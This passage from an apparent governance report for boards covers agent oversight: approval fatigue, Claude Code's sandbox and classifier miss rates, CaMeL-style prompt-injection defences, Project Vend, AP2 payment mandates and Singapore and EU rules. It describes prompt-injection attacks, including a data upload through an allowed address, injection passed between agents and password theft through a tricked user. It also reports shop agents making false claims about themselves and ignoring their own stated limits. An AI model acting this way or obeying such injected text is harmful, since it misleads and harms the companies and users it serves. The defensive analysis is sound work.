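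A company can test its reviewers with the vendor's method. It can occasionally add fake dangerous requests to the queue, make sure that approving them has no effect, and report to the board how many the reviewers refused. The online retailer that sends 400 actions a day to two employees has good reason to do this, since each of them would reach 50 requests in under two hours. They might do better than the testers because reviewing is their whole job, but the retailer would need to run the test to find out.

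People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users surely reject some plans because of taste rather than safety. But they probably think more carefully when asked to approve a few substantial decisions than when asked to approve every step.

### Users who stop approving and start interrupting

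Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps to watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong.

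The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety monitoring than that suggests. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The other common reasons were that they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. An interruption also has to come in time. PocketOS's agent did its damage in nine seconds, and a user monitoring the longest turns in Claude Code now has to keep watching for over 45 minutes.

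Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents and so gains from lighter rules, but its tester experiment supports the argument. European law requires human oversight for some AI systems, but that oversight can take forms other than approving every action.

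In the study's sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same share held for the retailer's 40,000 daily actions, requiring approval only for irreversible ones would leave 320 to review each day, or about 11 hours of work at two minutes each. Claude classified the actions in the sample, though, and nearly half came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo.

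### A sandbox around the agent

*Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox that Anthropic added to Claude Code in October 2025. The operating system enforces two limits on the agent's commands and any programs they start. These commands and programs can change files only in the agent's working folder, and they can reach only approved internet addresses, through a separate program that checks each connection. Both limits are necessary because an agent with open network access could send out passwords it had read, and an agent that could change any file might remove the network restriction.

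The agent doesn't need to ask permission to act within these limits. In Anthropic's internal use, permission prompts fell by 84%. The commands that no longer trigger a prompt are also safer, because the limits apply even when the developer isn't watching.

Users can still approve exceptions to the sandbox, so a tired user can still let the agent out. Anthropic was stricter with Claude Cowork, an agent for office workers, because it did not expect them to judge technical commands. The first version ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one, and no component could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's main program out because any fault in starting the virtual machine made the product unusable, but the code that the agent writes still runs inside. This suggests that companies should use an approval gate only where the approver knows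 enough to refuse.

The sandbox can also keep credentials away from the agent. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the customer's login details for the code repository stay outside the sandbox. A separate program checks that the agent is sending code to the right place and only then attaches the login details.

Enforced boundaries can still have gaps. Cowork needed to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on the approved list. An outsider showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to a stranger's account on those servers. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly", because the traffic went to a permitted address. Nobody had considered that permission to contact an address allows everything that can be done there. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own credential.

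Isolation also hid Cowork from the security software that many companies use to monitor their employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A board that wants its agents both isolated and monitored should check that the isolation has not prevented the monitoring.

### Software that approves in the user's place

Some work does not fit in a sandbox, because the agent has to use outside services or shared systems. For this Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which software decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the steps:

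1. Tools that cannot change anything run at once, as do narrow types of command that the user has approved in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because developers can review and reverse them.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that receives the user's messages and the proposed action. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action, or the material the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions.
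4. The classifier first gives a quick answer and leans towards blocking. If that answer is to block, it considers the action again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second answer stands.
5. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and the user takes over.

Anthropic has published several measurements of how much the classifier misses.

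| Who or what screened the actions | What they should have stopped | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 86.4% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | The same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7%, down from 12% |

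In March the classifier also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The 17% figure is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could be quite different. But those misses were real mistakes by a working agent, and Anthropic calls the figure "the honest number". In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise an agent to overwrite the work's history.

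Other evidence for auto mode is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so there were very few successful attacks for it to prevent.

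Auto mode catches more dangerous actions than the testers did, but it is still an approval gate rather than a hard limit, because a model makes the decision and sometimes gets it wrong. Suppose that 40 of the retailer's 40,000 daily actions are dangerous. At the testers' rate, about 35 would get through each day. At the classifier's 11% miss rate, four or five would, or roughly 1,600 a year, and the classifier would also block about 160 harmless actions a day. Error rates for coding commands may not apply to refunds, but any classifier will miss some dangerous actions. Caps and reversible actions limit the damage when that happens. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans in August, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

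### CaMeL: a plan that strangers cannot rewrite

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that hide instructions in an email or web page for an agent to follow. These attacks work because a language model receives everything as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. Training makes models more resistant, but Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

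CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, leaves the model as it is and changes the system around it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example in which a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A language model called the planner reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, finds Bob's address in it and sends a reminder to that address.
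2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planner never receives the email's text.
3. A second model, the reader, extracts the address. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything, and it can only return text in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from an email that an outsider may have written. Anything the program derives from the address keeps that label.
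5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user trusts, the email goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox to a stranger. The program has no step for forwarding anything, and the reader cannot add one. The instruction might still cause the reader to return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. An earlier design by Willison, which also kept the two models apart, had no defence against this substitution, so CaMeL adds the labels and the policy check. If the policy is to ask the user, however, the outcome again depends on someone reading a prompt.

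The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in email, messaging, banking and travel, plus attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all of the attacks at comparable task performance, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives its completion rate as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, tested an adapted version of CaMeL and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that it finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. These results suggest that CaMeL's security is more dependable than its usefulness, though the adaptation may have reduced the number of tasks it finished.

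CaMeL fails some tasks because its planner has to write the whole program before the system reads untrusted content such as an email. It cannot handle a request such as "do whatever the client asks in this message", where the steps come from that content.

### What researchers achieved in 2026

Several groups have tried to keep CaMeL's security while reducing its drawbacks. One difficult case is an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, where trusted buttons appear beside text written by strangers. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with many branches to cover whatever the screen might show. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add a step, but a fake button could still steer the agent into the wrong branch.

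By October, *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) had reported much better results. Its software hides the whole screen from the planner, then uncovers only the parts that fixed rules identify as trustworthy. If the agent needs a value from a hidden part, such as the name of a program recommended in a forum, the software first checks it against independent trusted sources. In one set of tests, the agent completed 86.2% of tasks with no successful attacks, while the design by Foerster and colleagues completed 18.5%. The user has to list trusted websites and contacts beforehand but does not have to confirm each sensitive step. Seip and colleagues wanted to avoid repeated confirmations because of fatigue.

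*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses no advance plan and instead checks where an action is going. It allows a payment or message to go to a recipient whom the user named, or whose details came from a structured field such as an email's sender line. If the recipient's details appear only in the body of a message, it blocks the action unless a fixed exception applies or a second model approves. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against the three models tested, and a stronger automated attacker succeeded in 0.6% of attempts on average. The check added less than half a second per task.

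*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a team of agents can be vulnerable even when CaMeL protects each one. In a demonstration with three agents, one read a database that contained a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent copied the result into its orders to the third, which treated the hidden instruction as part of those orders. A company that reviews its agents one at a time would miss this. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels fixed the problem. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with separate channels.

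The 12.9% is an average over five models and comes mostly from two older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that determined attackers have broken through every leading model's defenses in larger tests. The restrictions also reduce stronger models' performance less. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Using separate channels lowered the rate for those two by less than one additional point.

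### Who writes the policies, and what they leave out

CaMeL's inventors acknowledge that someone has to write its policies and keep them up to date. This makes Willison nervous, because after two decades in application security he still finds such settings hard to get right. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody audits centrally. They suggest sorting actions by risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check, and changes within the user's own files would need a light confirmation if untrusted data is involved. Irreversible or external actions would need full checks and strong approval.

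A company's delegation of authority is a good starting point for these policies. For example, a $5,000 limit on a buyer's orders can be written directly as a policy for the purchasing tool. A rule that buyers should use "reputable suppliers" can become a policy only once someone lists those suppliers and takes responsibility for the list.

Some policies set the order of events, such as requiring approval before payment. CaMeL checks each action only when the agent is about to take it, so it might not catch a missing approval until the end of a long task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the planner's whole program against such rules before it starts and returns any violation to the planner for repair. This check is conservative and may reject some safe plans.

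Staff can also undo policies. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. Administrators can lock the mode for a whole organisation and list actions that the classifier must never approve. A board can reasonably ask who in the company can change those settings.

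A careful policy can still fail if the harmful request comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud passwords to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. CaMeL's planner trusts the user's request, so it could have written the same step into its program. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes would not have flagged that step. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped the attack.

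Those limits would not have protected the foundry, since the procurement agent was only doing its permitted job. Lim and colleagues state that checks on destinations cannot catch harmful content sent to a legitimate recipient, and the same applies to an unwise offer. Someone who knows the supplier has to judge the offer, and enforced boundaries can help by leaving that person few enough requests to read each one properly.

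## Agents that spend money: Project Vend and signed payment mandates

Sandboxes and approval prompts control what an agent can reach and run. An agent that buys and sells can also make promises in the company's name, and companies already have rules for employees who do that. A delegation of authority typically sets conditions as well as a spending limit. The manufacturer's buyer, who may sign orders up to $5,000, might also have to use approved suppliers and get a colleague's countersignature above $2,000. The rules usually stop whoever places an order from approving the invoice. They also tend to cover contracts, new hires and credits to customers, because a company can owe money long before it pays.

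Anthropic has tried out what an agent does with this kind of authority and very few rules.

### A shop that lost money

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers on the office's messaging service. It ordered stock by email from Andon Labs, whose staff also filled the fridge.

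Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it lost money. Its balance fell most sharply when it bought a large batch of metal cubes, which had become an office joke, and priced them below cost. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Customers talked it into discount codes and free goods. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed that it was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

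Simple hard limits would have prevented much of this, although no limit would have made Claudius accept the $100. A checkout system that blocked any sale below cost would have stopped the losses on the cubes, and a cap on total discounts would have limited the other losses.

The agent also made false statements about itself and its dealings. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 31 March it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and the next day it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what caused this. A supplier dealing with such an agent would need better evidence of its authority than its own messages.

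### What helped in the second phase

In a December follow-up, also called *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and that the shop had opened branches in New York and London. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It had a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and it could collect payment before ordering.

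Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check both the price and the delivery date with its research tools before quoting either. Prices rose and waits lengthened, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic also put a separate agent, Clothius, in charge of selling custom T-shirts and similar goods, and thinks the clear division of work helped. The Decoder reports margins above 40% on some of those goods.

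Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up, the models improved at the same time, and the customers grew tired of pressing for discounts. Still, the procedure, though only a soft limit, seems to have worked well in ordinary trade. It worked less well against staff who were trying to trick the agent.

Anthropic kept one hard limit throughout by giving Claudius no means of paying, so a person had to make every purchase. But Claudius could still make promises. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its supervising agent were ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. At $260, the contract was too small for most spending caps to catch, and no money would have moved until January. Claudius also tried to hire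 an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A delegation of authority would have covered both cases.

### One agent supervising another

The supervising agent was a "chief executive" called Seymour Cash, which Anthropic added to set targets and curb the giveaways. It told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval and that every price needed a margin of at least 50%. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved.

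However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The shop loses only part of the price when it gives a discount, but all of it when it gives a refund or credit. A cap on the combined value of discounts, refunds, credits and gifts would cover every way the agent can give away money or goods.

Seymour Cash refused over 100 requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, but Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots, which would explain why neither objected to the onions.

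The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is also software checking an agent, and it missed only 11% of planted dangerous commands. At that rate, a supervisor would let through 11 of 100 bad proposals from Claudius. Seymour Cash would let through 89 if it approved bad proposals as readily as the rest. The two jobs differ too much for a strict comparison, but the designs may explain why the classifier did better. It judges one action at a time and never sees the agent's arguments for it. Seymour Cash had sales targets to meet and held long conversations with Claudius, some of which lasted all night and touched on "eternal transcendence". A company that wants one agent to check another should give the checker a narrow question, its own information and no stake in the sale.

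Andon Labs has since given agents more to do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months*, the company says a lead agent now directs others that handle procurement, customers and logistics. This does not show that the lead agent refuses bad requests more reliably than Seymour Cash did. In the coffee simulation by Sugiura and colleagues, a newer Claude model drove suppliers' prices down hard, so an agent that bargains too aggressively may now be a bigger risk to a company than one that gives away stock.

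### What the user signs and who checks it

Claudius could not pay for anything itself. For agents that can, Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, on 16 September 2025, with more than 60 partners according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy, on whose behalf and within what limits. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and the signature stops matching if anyone alters the text.

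The current version, 0.2, came out on 28 April 2026, PPC Land reports. It added purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced on the same day that an industry body for open standards would take over the protocol. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase in the user's absence works as follows:

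1. The agent turns the user's request into a set of limits. Software that contains no language model displays them, and the user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint.
2. That software signs two mandates. The checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate limits how it may pay. Both name the agent's own key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs a statement of its contents.
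4. The agent signs a final version of each mandate, tied to that basket by a hash, a short code computed from the seller's statement.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the card details, checks the payment mandate against the user's limits. The card network may do so too. If the mandate passes, the agent receives a payment token for that purchase.
6. The seller checks the basket against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket.
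7. The seller and the processor each return a signed receipt.

A user who is present approves the final basket instead of a set of limits. Whoever performs a check must use ordinary, predictable code for it, even if an AI agent does the rest of their work. A mandate is therefore an architectural constraint. Because other companies enforce it, it is harder for a faulty agent to get round, although AP2 lets one company play several or all of these roles.

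Shops appear to have been slower than payment companies to adopt agent payments. Google's Gemini assistant now makes purchases through AP2, in cooperation with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and users can set a hard spending cap (Newsroom America, *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*, 2026). They can also review what Gemini has bought on a new page (Rao and AssembleDebug, *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*, 2026). But Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, counted only 26 sites that had adopted the Universal Commerce Protocol, a companion standard through which agents find products and place orders. AP2 can work without that standard, so the count does not show how many sellers accept mandates.

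### One mandate and four requests

Suppose an office manager wants an agent to buy office supplies for up to €500 per order, from listed sellers, until Friday. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines limits for the amount, the sellers and the dates. "Office supplies" is harder to specify because the standard limit on items has no categories. It lists acceptable products by their codes and requires exact quantities. That works for buying one pair of shoes in either of two colours, but not for a week of unplanned orders. AP2 allows new kinds of limit, so suppose the sellers support one that accepts any product in a catalogue of 300 codes, and the manager lets the agent reuse the mandate for several orders.

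| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday: €310 of printer paper from a listed seller | Accepted | It is within every limit |
| Wednesday: €560 of folders from a listed seller | Refused by the credential provider | It is over €500 |
| Thursday: €150 of pens from an unlisted shop that charges 20% less | Refused by the credential provider | The shop is not on the list |
| Thursday: €480 of toner from a listed seller, for a printer the office scrapped last month | Accepted | It is within every limit |

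The toner is useless, but neither the seller nor the credential provider knows which printers the office owns. To catch the mistake, the company would have to check orders against its own equipment list or have someone in the office look at them. The signed record would even help the seller in a dispute, because it proves that the manager authorised orders of this kind. Refusing the pens also probably blocked a good purchase.

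The agent could still buy the refused folders by splitting them into two orders of €280. Ten orders of €490 would cost €4,900 by Friday without breaking any limit in the mandate. AP2 allows a reusable mandate to include a total budget, which works like the cumulative cap in the loss bound. With a budget of €1,000, the agent could place only two of those ten orders.

A mandate can also authorise too much if its writer confuses the units. The documentation defines the limit per order in cents, but its example of a total budget, 1000.00, appears to be in whole dollars. A programmer who entered a budget of 100000, meaning €1,000 in cents, could authorise €100,000. Citigroup's trader made a costlier mistake of the same kind. Test orders totalling just over €1,000 would expose the error in the budget.

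Another weakness is that only the seller checks the order against the catalogue. The credential provider sees the amount and the payee but, for privacy, only a hash of the basket. A careless listed seller could therefore accept an order for a €400 coffee machine, and the company would discover the purchase only if it later compared its receipts with the mandate. US brokers, by contrast, must keep their trading limits under their own control.

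### What record remains

After a purchase, the agent and the seller can hold the checkout mandate and its receipt, while the agent and the payment companies can hold the payment mandate and its receipt. Anyone with all four documents can recompute the hashes to confirm that they belong together, which makes them a good start on an audit trail. But AP2 leaves open how long each party must keep its documents, how an investigator obtains them and who wins a dispute. It also does not cover how the agent turns a user's request into limits. If the agent gets this wrong and the user signs without reading, an accurate record of what they signed will still be misleading about what they wanted.

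Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service all have accurate records, but nothing links the charge to the user's instruction. If AP2 were the only way to pay, the purchase should fail because the agent has no mandate. However, if the shop has a saved card and accepts the agent's login, the agent can buy the shirt without a mandate. A company that relies on mandates must also remove its agents' other ways to pay, including cards saved on suppliers' websites.

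A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would require some agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the separate companies' records.

### The person behind the agent

Even complete records may not show a seller which company an agent's order binds. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call this the "legal attribution gap". They argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical access, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what authority it acts. In their example, a bank's payment agent, Alice, deals with a corporate customer's treasury agent, Bob. Each has a valid access token, but the bank's limits on Alice, the customer's limits on Bob and the credit agreement between the two companies are in documents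 that neither agent can read while making a payment.

They consider AP2 closer than any other current protocol to a proper chain of authority, but still inadequate. For an AP2 mandate, the six questions in their account of the gap have the following answers.

| Question | What the mandate contributes |
|---|---|
| For whom does the agent act? | A signature by the user or by the agent's provider, who vouches for the user |
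| Did that person or company authorise the act? | The signed limits, but no proof that the signer was entitled to set them |
| Did they have legal capacity to act? | Nothing |
| What rights and duties follow? | The goods and the price; other terms depend on the seller's contract |
| Can anyone enforce them? | Evidence, but no procedure |
| Who bears a loss? | Nothing; card network rules and existing contracts decide |

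A card's issuer knows its customer, so the claim that nobody can identify the person behind an agent is too strong for an ordinary card purchase. Courts can also attribute an agent's acts to a company without any new technology, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. Blycha and colleagues themselves cite a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, in which the court held a company to its trading algorithm's conduct whether or not any person had foreseen the trades. They argue more convincingly that courts settle such questions slowly and after the loss, while businesses want answers beforehand. They report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts. They also quote Anthropic's statement, in the filing for its share sale, that it is unclear when an agent's actions bind the user or the company that deployed it.

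The proposed remedy is a public register that ties every agent to a responsible person or company, and software that checks contracts and authority before each action. Its proponents designed it themselves, and simulations to test it are still running. It would do little for the first companies to join, because the benefit grows with the share of businesses that register.

The most practical gap for a board is that the office manager's signature shows that the manager approved €500 per order, but not that the company lets the manager spend that much. Under the doctrine of ostensible authority, the company can still be bound if its words or conduct led the seller to believe that the manager had that authority. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether a credential that an agent presents could count as such conduct, and it is also unclear whether a mandate could.

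A company can deal with part of this by keeping the signing key in its purchasing system instead of giving it to employees. The system would sign a mandate only after checking the employee's limit and obtaining any countersignature, which none of AP2's standard limits requires. AP2 does not yet cover one agent passing its authority to another, so a lead agent that divides a budget among other agents, as at Andon Labs, would need a separate mandate for each of them. Mandates also cover only purchases, so the company would still need a rule for promises such as the onion contract. It could tell suppliers in writing that messages from its agents do not bind it without a signed order, which should make it harder for suppliers to claim they relied on an agent's word.

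## Singapore's framework for AI agents and the European Union's AI Act

Signed mandates leave each company to decide what its agents may commit it to, but Singapore and the European Union offer more general direction. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary framework for companies that use AI agents. The European Union's AI Act is binding and carries large fines, but the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before companies commonly used agents. The Act's strictest rules do not cover most agents that buy, sell or write software, so a European board overseeing such agents may get more help from Singapore's framework than from the Act.

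### What Singapore recommends

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A court could still look to the framework when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, which was the question in the Air Canada case.

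IMDA wants companies to begin by deciding whether a job suits an agent at all. Access to sensitive data or actions that are hard to reverse would make a mistake more harmful, while a complicated task or contact with untrusted websites would make one more likely. The company should then limit three things:

- **Tools and data.** The agent gets least-privilege access.
- **Autonomy.** For routine processes, the agent follows a written procedure instead of planning every step itself.
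- **Area of impact.** The company can take a malfunctioning agent offline, and it runs risky work in a closed environment.

The written procedure is the weakest of these because it is only a soft limit unless software enforces the order of the steps. IMDA accepts that some risk will remain and leaves each company to decide whether it can tolerate that risk.

Each agent should also have its own identity, which the company may tie to a person, a department or a supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have, and the company should record each delegation. A purchasing system that checks an employee's limit before it signs a mandate would follow this rule. IMDA acknowledges that current login systems make this difficult. They usually fix permissions in advance and assume a single user, but an agent may act for several people or create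 other agents.

On accountability, IMDA recommends requiring approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Requests for approval should be short and clear, and a person reviewing a complex plan should be able to edit it as well as accept or refuse it. Companies should also audit whether their reviewers are still effective. In a May update, IMDA added two measures of this: how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond. Extreme response times are easy to interpret. If a request takes two minutes to understand and is typically approved after four seconds, reviewers can't be reading it properly. Override rates are harder to interpret because a low rate could mean a good agent or a careless reviewer, which is a reason to plant test requests as well.

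The technical advice covers the agent both before and after launch. Before launch, the company tests whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. It then introduces the agent gradually and keeps monitoring it. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent shows why this is needed. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the improved version did much better at Anthropic, but lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

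Finally, companies should tell users what an agent can do, which data it can reach and what users are responsible for. IMDA also wants employees to keep the skills to do the work without the agent. PocketOS would have found it harder to rebuild its records by hand if its staff had forgotten how the bookings worked.

### Help-desk requests in three tiers

IMDA revised the framework after comments from more than 60 companies. The revised version distinguishes controls built into a system's structure or rules from those that exist only in the agent's instructions. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that launched with few security controls, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. IMDA also advises companies to try forbidden actions before launch. Citigroup would have discovered its disabled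 check if it had repeated such a test after each software change.

Another case study describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, replaced its own IT help-desk system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, fell into the lowest tier. For these, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software.

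Sorting requests like this is a sensible way to choose the few actions that deserve a person's attention, but the lowest tier looks riskier than its label suggests. A stranger who impersonates an employee and asks for a new password will also confirm the agent's proposal. Dayos can reverse the reset at the next audit, but the stranger will still know whatever they read in the meantime. Unless the system separately verifies who is asking, access requests belong in the middle tier. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year on software licences but gives no error rate, and Dayos sells the platform on which it built the agent.

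### What boards must do in Singapore

IMDA's framework makes an organisation's "key decision makers" responsible for setting the goals for using agents, defining the permitted uses (including limits on data), and establishing the overall approach to governance (including how staff escalate problems). This resembles the division of labour that Sharma and Evans and colleagues propose, in which directors set boundaries and managers enforce them. But IMDA's examples of key decision makers range from board members to department leaders. A board could therefore follow the framework while leaving all three tasks to managers, so it has to decide for itself which to keep.

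The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, is more specific about who is responsible. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The board and senior management must oversee AI risks effectively, with clear accountability. Their duties include setting the institution's policies, procedures and risk appetite, meaning how much risk it is willing to take. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), an institution is also accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate for it.

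Breaching a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when assessing how risky an institution is. This gives a bank that depends on its regulator's goodwill a strong incentive to comply.

The guidelines take effect in two stages. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements for oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027. The requirements for controls over an AI system's life cycle, and for the staff and skills to run them, follow a year later. Directors will have that year to decide what they want to control before the detailed controls are due. During that time, however, a bank could have a board-approved AI policy and still lack some of the controls needed to carry it out.

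Tan adds that MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance financial firms need for agents. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes some preparatory work, a framework by MAS and several firms for authorising an agent's actions, bringing in a person and recording each decision. In one use, agents make routine payments within predefined mandates. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that the government is also considering firmer rules outside finance.

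### Which business agents the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act does not define an agent, but Nannini, Smith and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that agents fit every part of its definition of an AI system, which covers varying levels of autonomy and effects on "physical or virtual environments". Most of the Act's duties, however, apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is on a list that includes recruitment and decisions about credit. A high level of autonomy does not by itself make a system high-risk.

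| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers customers and pays refunds | Usually not | Not on the list, though customers must know that they are dealing with AI |
| Negotiates with suppliers | No | Not on the list |
| Writes and installs software | Usually not | Not on the list, though other EU laws may cover the finished product |
| Screens or ranks job applicants | Yes | The list includes recruitment |
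| Assigns work according to employees' past behaviour | Yes | The list includes this use |
| Assesses whether a person can repay a loan | Yes | The list includes individuals' creditworthiness |

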